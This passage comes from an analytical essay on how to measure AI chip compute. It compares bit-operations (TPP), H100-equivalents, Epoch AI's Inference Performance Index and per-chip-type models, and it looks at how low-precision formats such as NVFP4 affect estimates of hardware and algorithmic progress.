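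TPP is also a poor measure of how much useful training an operation does. It counts a 4-bit operation as a quarter of a 16-bit one, far less than the 63% to 92% implied by the large NVFP4 runs.

A forecaster can still get the right total with TPP by measuring algorithmic progress as the fall in bit-operations, which counts the precision gain as algorithmic progress. In the four-year example, developers need 81 times fewer operations and use half as many bits in each, so they need 162 times fewer bit-operations. Performance per dollar grows 2.86-fold in bit-operations, the same as in BF16, and 2.86 × 162 gives the correct total of 463.

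For a run that mixes formats, the forecaster can use the average number of bits. Luo and colleagues ran 72% of operations in FP8 and 28% in BF16, an average of 10.24 bits. This cuts bit-operations by a factor of 1.56 compared with using 16 bits throughout, which equals the maximum speed-up their mix allowed. However, the TPP figure has to match the format of the run. Dividing the bit-operations of an 8-bit run on a GB300 by 60,000 instead of 40,000 would overstate the chip's speed by half.

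### Measuring a real workload

H100-equivalents and TPP are both calculated from peak arithmetic speeds, which are a poor guide to how well a chip serves a trained model. To produce each token, chips have to read the model's weights from memory. A large model is also spread over many chips, which have to exchange results. If either step is slow, faster arithmetic doesn't help much.

Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index, described in Li (2026), *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, adds memory and communication between chips to the usual comparison of FLOP/s. *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026), a company blog post from Nexithon Technologies, describes some of the results. The index models agentic workloads, in which an AI system works through a task in many steps. By this measure, a GB300 has about 25 times the capacity of an H100, though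 its 8-bit speed is only 2.5 times as high. With the same silicon, connecting chips in groups of 72 instead of eight gives about 1.9 times as much capacity per chip.

In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li combined the index with Epoch AI's chip sales data. Capacity for agentic inference grew 4.6-fold in a year, about 1.8 times the 2.6-fold growth in 8-bit computing power.

These growth rates alone don't show whether precision contributed to the gap. If the index assumes that every chip runs the model in 8 bits, precision contributes nothing. If it assumes that Blackwell chips run in 4 bits and older chips in 8, part of the gap is a precision gain. The comparison between the GB300 and the H100 gives a rough idea of how much is possible:

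25 ≈ 2.5 (8-bit speed) × 1.9 (larger groups) × 5.3 (everything else)

Moving from 8 bits to 4 triples the GB300's peak speed and roughly halves the weight data it has to read. If precision contributed a factor of three, memory and other improvements would still account for a factor of about 1.8. Precision could contribute more than that factor of three, because smaller weights also leave room in memory to serve more users at once.

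Precision seems to matter in NVIDIA's own tests. Wccftech's *NVIDIA's Blackwell Ultra Pushes Agentic AI Performance to New Heights* attributes the GB300's high throughput to both the 72-chip groups and the NVFP4 format, but doesn't separate their effects. To isolate the effect of the format, an analyst could run the same workload on the same chip in NVFP4 and in a higher-precision format.

A workload measure also depends on how quickly each user needs an answer. Nexithon Technologies reports industry benchmark results for systems built from NVIDIA's Rubin chips. When handling 1,536 requests at once, a system produced about 48,900 tokens per second in total, or 32 for each user. When handling five, it produced about 800 in total, or 161 for each user. The total differs by a factor of about 60 on the same type of machine, so analysts have to hold the speed per user constant when they compare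 chips.

Software can also raise capacity. In another test that Nexithon Technologies describes, WEKA and Nebius ran a model on one server with eight Blackwell chips and got 3.7 times as much output per GPU-hour by storing earlier results instead of recomputing them. This gain would be counted as extra capacity in an index that included it, but as algorithmic progress in an estimate based on falling prices, like the one by Gundlach and colleagues, so multiplying the two would count it twice. It would be better to pair the index with the amount of computation a task takes, which depends on the size of the model and the number of tokens it uses.

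Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the index as a better measure of inference capacity. It shouldn't replace a training measure, because training processes many tokens in parallel. Chips can therefore do much more arithmetic each time they read the weights, and memory is less of a bottleneck. Using the 4.6-fold growth in a training forecast could overstate a year's growth in compute by a factor of up to 1.8.

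### Modelling each type of chip separately

Shafiq and Biewer doubt that any single unit will work for much longer, because chips differ in the kinds of operation they perform as well as in format. The startup FuriosaAI, for example, built its RNGD chip around tensor contractions, which generalise matrix multiplication. Shafiq and Biewer say one of these operations does meaningfully more computation per unit of data than an ordinary GPU operation. Other companies, such as Groq, put memory directly on the processor, so the standard figures for external memory don't apply to their chips.

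They propose a separate model for each type of chip. For GPUs, for instance, an analyst would list the current limits in chip design, in the tools and factories that produce the chips, and in the software and networks around them. The analyst would then track efforts to remove each limit and estimate what would happen if one succeeded.

This approach could work well for precision. A model of GPUs could treat the gap between Blackwell's peak 4-bit speed and its actual training speed as a software problem, and estimate the effect of narrowing that gap on chips developers already own. A trend in peak speed can't capture such a gain.

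Shafiq and Biewer say they're at an early stage and have yet to publish a detailed method, so forecasters have no numbers to use. They also expect GPUs to remain dominant until about 2028, and accept that extrapolating current trends may not cause large errors before then.

One commenter, who researches how to measure computation, liked the proposal's breadth but asked who would benefit from it. He warned that covering such a complex industry both broadly and in depth would quickly exhaust the team's resources. Shafiq replied that he had several ideas about the proposal's value but was still working on them.

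The same commenter would prefer one general measure based on information theory, which credits an operation with the uncertainty it removes about its output. Multiplying by a number already known to be zero would count for nothing. He criticises weighting by bits because a program whose inputs and results all fit in a 4-bit format gets 16 times the credit when run in 64 bits, though it achieves nothing more. An information measure would give both versions the same credit.

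This criticism of bit-weighting is fair, but the information an operation produces is hard to use in forecasts. It depends on the data, so a specification sheet could list only an upper limit for the chip. It also wouldn't show how much a model learns from each operation. Training the same model in two formats and comparing the loss is a more direct way to find out.

### Matching hardware measures to algorithmic estimates

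For each hardware measure, the table gives the estimate of algorithmic progress that would count a precision gain once.

| Hardware measure | Treatment of a move to fewer bits | Matching measure of algorithmic progress |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed 16-bit trend, as in Pilz and colleagues | Leaves it out | Fall in training time on one machine that supports both formats |
| 8-bit H100-equivalents | Leaves it out, except when older chips have no 8-bit circuits | Fall in 8-bit operations, counting each 16-bit operation as two |
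| Highest available format | Counts it when the hardware arrives | Fall in nominal FLOP, but only once developers have switched |
| Format in use | Counts it when developers switch | Fall in nominal FLOP |
| Bit-operations (TPP) | Cancels it out, except for extra speed like the GB300's in 4 bits | Fall in bit-operations |
| Inference Performance Index | Counts it only if newer chips run the model in fewer bits | For inference only: fall in operations per task, if the index lets formats vary |
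| Separate model for each type of chip | Depends on the format chosen for each type | None until the models have numbers |
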